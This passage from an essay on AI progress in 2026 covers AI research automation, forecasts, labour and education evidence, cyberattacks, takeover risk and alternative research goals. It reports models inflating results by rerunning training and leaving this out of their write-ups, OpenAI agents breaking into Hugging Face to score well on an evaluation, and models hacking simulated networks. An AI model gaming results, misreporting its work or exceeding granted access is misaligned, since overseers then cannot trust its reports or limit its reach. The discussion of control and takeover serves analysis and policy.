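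One such task may be coming up with good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test of whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

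Neither model's method came close to matching the human one. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one got a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's write-up omitted them. A laboratory that used either model as a researcher would have to check everything the model reported.

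Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training, but they still did not match its full gain. This suggests that models struggle to carry out ideas, as well as to come up with them. But the test sets a high bar, because it compares AI with a single idea that worked well enough for people to publish. Many human researchers with the same budget would presumably not have found anything as good either.

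Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgment more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In July they gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did all the engineering and wrote their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

Team members spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. According to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They also spent less than half their budget for using AI models. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they added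 caveats instead of trying something else.

The team acknowledges that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and that Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the work, are known sceptics of explosive progress. A reader also pointed out that the software around the model may have caused some of the failures, such as poor budgeting. Perhaps the most interesting finding is that the agents could tell what was wrong with a weak paper but couldn't fix it, since fixing projects that aren't working is a large part of research.

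### What the laboratories report

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* (May 2026) that AI had automated a major component of AI research, since most people he met at the leading laboratories now programmed entirely through AI systems. OpenAI reported in July that it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the low-level programs that run its own models. This cut the cost of serving the models by 20%, according to 程 (2026) in *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归*. Both kinds of work have clear measures of success.

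Anthropic let a small METR team spend 11 weeks inside the company examining its research, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

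Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

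A laboratory might exaggerate its progress to attract investors or understate it to avoid alarming regulators. In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

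Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect, saying informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast:

- Better software and more computing power both improve AI. If they contributed equally before and only software has sped up, software progress must be three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
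- Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

The match between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's figure assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, and METR (2026) had warned in May that an Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. But if both figures are about right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace. That is still a large effect, but it suggests that something other than labour already limits progress.

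Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, also reaches a mixed conclusion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that "it could still go either way". He argues that AI's contribution to research labour has grown much faster than he expected. He thinks the speed-up counts against the most extreme view of how much experiments limit progress, which is that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't rule out the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

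### From AI 2027 to the November forecast

The AI Futures Project is less hesitant. When it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought 2027 was the most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

They then revised their forecasts as new evidence came in. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029. In the spring he moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

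METR's report prompted a much bigger one, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That was five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

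All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to reach the first forecast.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
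|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on research per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can cause an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
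| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR estimates based on that data. The full model also performed badly, and Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why it gave the actual speed-up such a low probability. The earliest date in the table comes from a version of that model.

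The forecast depends most on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. In the typical run behind the February date, AI matches the median human researcher at this by September 2026. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues watched agents abandon promising directions on poor evidence. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better than those agents, but outsiders can't easily check. Repeating the July study with newer models would help test the forecast, because agents' judgment should be improving quickly if Lifland and colleagues are right.

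A superhuman AI researcher would not guarantee an explosion, because r might still be less than 1. But Davidson points out that automating research would make progress much faster, even if the pace never increased again. Suppose automation made research ten times as fast overnight, so that doubling AI's capability took about five weeks instead of a year. With r = 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. AI would still become 16 times as capable within 18 months, and the fifth doubling would be the first to take longer than a year.

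## Does greater capability quickly change the world?

Even if AI became 16 times as capable in 18 months, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most of the economy to take decades to change. Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect enormous effects within a few years. Both sides can explain why AI's economic effects have been small so far, so the size of those effects in 2026 is weak evidence for either side. A better test is how the effects changed when the models suddenly improved. METR's time horizons lengthened enormously between March 2025 and November 2026, and the two sides would expect different economic effects from an improvement that large.

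### What each side should expect

If slow-moving organisations are what holds AI back, much more capable models should do little to speed up change. Firms should report using AI long before they report gaining much from it. Results should also depend heavily on how people use it, so that similar systems help in one school and do nothing in another.

If limited capability is what holds AI back, its effects on the world should speed up soon after progress in the models does, and adoption should get easier with each generation.

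Neither side predicts that every field will change at the same speed, so one fast or slow case doesn't by itself refute either view. Rapid change in a field full of rules and approvals would be a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, while a long delay in a field without such obstacles would be a problem for their opponents.

### Young workers and French firms

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three-fifths grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89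 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, as Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap would predict. Where AI mainly complements workers, employment was flat or rising.

The gap had been 15% in July 2025. If it started from zero in November 2022, it grew by about 5.6 percentage points a year until July 2025 and by about 4.4 a year after that. The models improved far more in the second period, but the gap did not widen faster. This fits the slow view, although employers hiring in early 2026 may have been reacting to what AI could do a year earlier.

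AI may not have caused all of this, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI.

Studies in Europe have reached similar conclusions. A Banque de France note from October 2026, *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. An Irish government report also found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring, according to Gizmodo. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine the total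 effect on jobs.

French firms also report more use than benefit. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, conducted between February and April. About 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users, or roughly one in five firms of that size, said they had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderate loss of jobs. Genre and Parpais conclude that using AI well is now a harder problem than adopting it, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would say.

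### Tutors and laboratory novices

Randomised trials can separate AI's effect from everything else that happened at the same time more easily than surveys can. Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results.

| Setting | What the students received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
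| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy lessons with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Access to a tutor within the course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) equates the gain there to more than a year of typical progress and reports that the strongest students gained most. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same university course.

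These trials used different tools, students and measures, and Google was testing its own product, so their results shouldn't be averaged. But the intelligence of the models doesn't easily explain the spread in results, since even an excellent AI tutor can't help students who don't use it. The best result came where teachers ran the sessions. This suggests that AI can have a large effect within weeks if a school organises itself around it, but that few schools will get that effect just by buying a subscription.

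Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a case where the obstacle was physical. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks modelled on the construction of a virus, to work through in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading AI models, which already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge.

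Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A more sensitive analysis, which pooled all the tasks, estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, though the data were also consistent with no improvement. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

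The participants' chat logs help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. The much better models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of those mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Watching someone's hands seems to teach things that text doesn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see something similar in the payroll data, where employment has risen among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice.

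### Money moves quickly

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* takes these figures from the company's securities filing of 2 November. Twelvefold growth in a year from such a large base is very hard to reconcile with the idea that customers always take decades to adopt a new technology.

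Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. Even a software business can run short of chips and electricity. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing.

Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be much more or less than what they gain. Most of the French firms using AI were presumably paying for it without having seen a productivity gain. Anthropic's revenue is also small relative to the whole economy, at an annual rate of $68 billion, or less than a quarter of 1% of US output. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that Anthropic's sales show rapid early adoption, while the slow work of reorganising firms has barely begun. But that reply depends on the gains staying small as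 spending grows, and another year or two of growth like this would be a demanding test of it.

### Attackers did not wait

Cyberattacks changed faster than jobs or schools. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). For several months, little seemed to change as a result. On 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

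On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed to test a company's own defences. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

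The agency's phrase is a judgment and isn't based on a count. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but worked faster and more cheaply, searched more thoroughly and never got tired. They were also noisy, so defenders could easily detect them, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The rise therefore came from making existing methods cheaper, which did not require the best models available, let alone anything close to superintelligence.

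The best models can now do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke into it in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. They started with a connection to the network but no passwords for its main systems, and AISI told them only the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

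Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- An important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first.
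- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

The absence of responders matters a great deal. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, August 2026) describes simulated attacks by the US cybersecurity agency CISA on two organisations. Its testers got into both. Staff at a water facility noticed quickly and shut them out, while a government organisation failed to act on its own alerts. An AI intruder would presumably do much worse against the water facility. On the other hand, AISI points out that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could make the models more successful than they were in its test.

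### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Three features seem to matter: whether the work happens entirely in software, whether anyone can quickly check the result, and whose permission it needs.

| Use of AI | Entirely in software? | Quick to check? | Who must agree? | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Marked rise within months |
| Finding and fixing flaws in software | Yes | Mostly | The software's maker | Record numbers of fixes |
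| Improving an organisation's defences | Mostly | No | Managers and technical staff | Slow |
| Doing junior office work | Mostly | Sometimes | Employers | Gap in hiring widening steadily |
| Teaching | Partly | No | Schools and students | From clear gains to clear losses |
| Helping novices in a laboratory | No | After days or weeks | Nobody, within the trial | No significant difference |

Comparing attackers with defenders is especially informative because both can use the same models. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker has to find out whether a weakness can be exploited. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) cites NCSC examples in which a defender has to get a budget approved, agree a time for installing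 updates, or persuade someone to allow a firewall change that might break something.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe expected defenders to do better than this. In July, his *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argued that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. It also noted that attackers had been able to use AI for deception for several years without transforming their methods. Some of what he expected has happened. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand flaws in a month. But a fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it, and AI has sped up the work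 programmers control much more than installation, which needs a manager's approval.

No single feature explains all of these cases. The laboratory novices needed nobody's permission and had clear standards of success, but they still had to do the work by hand. Employers can decide for themselves whom to hire, yet the effect on young workers has grown steadily rather than explosively. It is also easy to find a pattern in a handful of cases after seeing how they turned out, so a fairer test would be to apply it to a case that is still undecided. One such case is replacing the old software that runs banks and air traffic control systems. Programmers can do this work and test much of it, but many people have to approve it. If AI leads to the replacement of many such systems within two or three years, permission matters less than the earlier cases suggest.

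On the evidence so far, both sides are right about different activities. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades looks plausible for schools, hospitals and most large organisations. It was far too long for computer crime, where a visible change in the world came a few months after an AI system first succeeded in a test.

### Rapid cures

Finding a cure involves all three obstacles, since a drug needs physical tests, a long wait for the results and many people's approval. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, so a superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. Testing and preparation for manufacturing took another eleven months, even with governments and companies moving unusually fast, and the United States authorised the vaccine in December.

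The example also partly supports Amodei's hopes. Vaccines usually take many years, but people moved much faster once they badly wanted one, and they might do so again for a drug that obviously worked. Governments and the public would have to decide to do that, though, and more capable AI would help mainly by giving them better drugs to decide about. If Amodei's forecast is right, the number of promising drugs entering trials should rise sharply first, and approvals should follow within a few years. If many more drugs enter trials but approvals barely change, the slow view will have been right about medicine, even if the models become much more capable.

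### Sudden takeover

Slow adoption is much less reassuring about takeover, because an AI system can obtain access that nobody gave it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15 hours and $168 are a better guide to how quickly such a system could gain access than the decades factories took to reorganise around electricity.

An AI system with access to computers would still be far from controlling a country. Factories, power stations and armies depend on people and machinery, and people can disconnect a computer that misbehaves. The system might use stolen money or persuasion to get people to act for it, but they would work at human speed, which would give others more chances to notice. So the evidence from 2026 supports the fear of sudden, widespread damage better than the fear of sudden and lasting control. A successful break-in is enough to cause damage, but the system would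 have to keep overcoming human resistance to stay in control.

People can fight back only if they notice the intrusion. The attacks of autumn 2026 were easy to detect, but according to Martin, the NCSC warned that future attacks may be harder to detect if the makers of attack software prioritise stealth. Saxe estimates that open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and attackers can remove the safeguards from open models. If that gap holds, criminals could have hacking ability similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's during 2027, when many organisations will still be waiting for approval to install the previous year's fixes.

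## Research goals proposed instead

The results of using AI in schools, offices and hospitals depend heavily on how people use it, so AI research might do better to aim at something other than what a machine can do alone. Critics and companies have proposed at least six such goals. A replacement for AGI should be more clearly defined than AGI and let researchers measure their progress, or it will have the same faults. Systems built for the new goal must also compete with general systems, which customers can already buy. People who fear superhuman AI will want to know whether pursuing the new goal would avoid it or lead to it anyway.

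### Augmenting people

The oldest alternative is J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), published four years after the Dartmouth summer. Licklider, a psychologist, had recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957. He reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to find that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

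Licklider wanted a computer to do the preparatory work for his research while he worked. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data and plot the outcome. He distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, in which people do whatever work is left over. Some jobs supervising AI today resemble the work in those systems more than the partnership he wanted.

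In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) went further and treated the person and the tools as one system to improve, along with the person's training, language and methods. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect designing a house on a screen with help from a computer "clerk". The clerk works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

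Engelbart also proposed using each improvement to make the next one, starting with tools for computer programmers. This resembles Good's self-improving machine, except that the process depends on people and can go only as fast as they learn.

Augmentation is a clearer goal than AGI in one respect, because researchers can compare people who have a tool with people who don't. But they have to decide what to measure. Erler and Müller (2025) point out in *AI as IA* that a calculator helps someone get the right answer without making them better at mathematics. Similarly, a laboratory could raise students' scores while they have access to AI but lower their scores a month after they lose it.

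### How well people and AI work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large synthesis of the evidence. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and separated two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a person with AI does better than the person alone, which is called augmentation. The other is whether the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, which is called synergy.

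On average, the human-AI pairs showed augmentation, beating people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but not synergy, because they fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pairs did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the pairs did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't.

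Generative AI has not changed the average much. The same researchers now run a review in which AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and update the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers up to October, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average pair at about the 70th percentile of people working alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

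Medicine has some of the best individual trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Those assigned to use AI saw GPT-5's suggestions after giving a first answer. The measure was how often the right diagnosis was among a participant's top three. The paper also summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways of working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues with GPT-4. The three trials scored answers differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

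| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 participants | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Doctors in the kidney trial also missed possible gains in accuracy by rejecting correct advice. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but doctors accepted the correction in only 85 of them. They were much better at resisting bad advice, and only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The trial used tidy written cases with a single diagnosis, and a hospital ward is messier, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 could replace the doctors.

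AI can still make a specialist's work safer. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Assessments written with help from Google's medical AI contained clinically significant errors 13.1% of the time, compared with 24.3% without it. The cardiologists could also correct the AI, which once described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the scan report but withdrew the claim when a cardiologist asked about it. This is augmentation, but a comparison with unaided cardiologists can't show whether there was synergy.

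*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found synergy in answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Talking to GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their chance of being right by an estimated 24 percentage points. Talking to Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised it by 16 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

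Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more out of it, though they were no better at solving problems by themselves. Conversation also seems to matter, because the gains on questions the AI got wrong disappeared when the researchers applied their method to an older dataset in which people received fixed advice and couldn't reply. But both models in the main experiment are far behind those of late 2026, and a partner can add little to a model that gets nearly every question right.

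This is the main threat to augmentation from general systems. If an employer keeps a person only to approve or overrule an AI that is better at the task, the person will often make the results worse, and the employer will notice. Augmentation is more likely to last where the work can be divided. In the 2026 review, human-AI pairs that split a task into separate parts showed more synergy, although the experiments differed in other ways too. Augmentation may also last where the person knows something the AI doesn't, or where the law requires or the customer wants a human to answer for the decision. An employer might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to have a human accountable, and Brynjolfsson would add that workers keep their bargaining power.

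Augmentation doesn't avoid superhuman AI either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of how much AI helped people was whether it outperformed them. A laboratory that wanted only to help doctors would therefore have a good reason to build a system that outperforms them. Licklider conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He expected people and machines to work as partners in the interim, which might last 10 years or 500.

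### Many specialised systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought AI could reach superintelligent ability without anyone building a single superintelligent agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this alternative comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stops. Some services develop new services. In a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) said that "comprehensive" in the name plays the role of "general" in AGI. If the services together can supply whatever people ask for, the collection is general even though no single service is.

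Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that this should be safe. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a small goal with a deadline, and a translator gains nothing from acquiring resources such as power stations. Engineers could also test each service before release because they would know its purpose, which answers much of Gebru and Torres's complaint about testing.

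An AI system can still use unbounded methods to complete a bounded task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the limited goal of scoring well on an evaluation. Drexler also wanted developers to restrict the information and resources each service can access, and the incident suggests that these restrictions matter more than the size of the task.

Drexler meant his model partly as a forecast, and it has been only moderately accurate. He was right that automating AI research piece by piece would speed it up. He also argued that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide, but the leading companies sell general models that work as agents, and customers buy them. One reason may be that a customer with an open-ended goal, such as making money with little supervision, would rather instruct one agent than assemble twenty services. In Drexler's favour,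 most people still give these agents specific jobs, and a general model that runs thousands of separate jobs looks much like a collection of services.

A more recent version starts from the cost of energy. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose "societies" of small language models, each superhuman in one domain. They think general models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have precise formal languages, and that other fields need something similar first. Their method has four steps:

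1. Collect a small set of reliable texts, such as medical textbooks and journal articles.
2. Extract a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as a drug and the disease it treats.
3. Follow chains of links through the graph to generate questions with worked reasoning.
4. Train a small model on those questions, and reward it for following a correct chain as well as for reaching the right answer.

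In medicine, researchers used about 24,000 such tasks to train a model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Belova and colleagues report that it beat larger general models on 3,675 questions from 15 medical fields. A later model less than half that size outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest problems in another test. Those two models are now old, and neither result shows how a society of specialized models would perform.

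Within a society, a coordinating model would split a question among the specialists. For a patient with diabetes and kidney disease, the pharmacology model would have to run after others have assessed kidney function, which affects which drugs are safe. The specialists could question one another, and a final stage would check the combined answer against clinical guidelines or physical laws. A hospital could add a model for a rare disease without retraining the rest.

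This goal is clearer than AGI because progress is easy to measure one domain at a time, but the coordinator's role is still vague. It has to interpret ambiguous requests, identify which fields are relevant and in what order, and recognise when two experts disagree because of a hidden assumption. These abilities are a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. A small coordinator might perform the role badly, and a good one might be hard to distinguish from the general model it was supposed to replace.

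Specialised models also have to stay ahead of general models, and the protein-design results suggest that their lead can shrink quickly. They could still be useful for being cheaper and more private, even if general models produced better results. Belova and colleagues estimate that a small model on a phone uses 0.005 to 0.01 joules per token (a piece of a word), compared with tens of joules for a large model in a data centre.

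Neither proposal avoids superhuman AI or is presented as a way to avoid it. Drexler expected the services to improve AI recursively, and warned that they could help criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build. Belova and colleagues say their society would approach the breadth of AGI as it grew. Erler and Müller ask whether narrow superintelligences could coexist stably or whether AGI would soon follow.

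### A system that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, whom Vallor questioned about the word "superhuman", is one of the people most worried by AI agents. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI", which would understand the world without trying to change it. That June he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data and give each theory a probability. An inference machine would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Today's chatbots are trained partly to imitate people and partly to produce answers people approve of, and Bengio thinks both can teach a system to deceive. Scientist AI would instead treat a company's statement that its drug is safe as evidence about what the company says, and then estimate separately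 whether the drug is safe.

This goal gives researchers a precise measure of success. If the system assigns a probability of 70% to each of a thousand claims, about 700 should turn out true. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a forecaster who always predicts the average chance of rain is well calibrated but not very useful. Established scoring rules reward forecasters for being informative as well as honest about uncertainty. This goal is much clearer than AGI, and success is much easier to measure.

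Competition is a harder problem, because customers mostly want AI to do the work. Bengio proposes that Scientist AI could also guard other companies' agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

The threshold would have to be extremely low. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guard allows anything with less than a 0.1% chance of harm. If every action were just under the threshold, the guard would let through about ten harmful ones a day. With a threshold of one in a billion, the expected number would fall to about one every 270 years. But nobody could directly check the accuracy of the guard's one-in-a-billion estimates, because that would take billions of examples.

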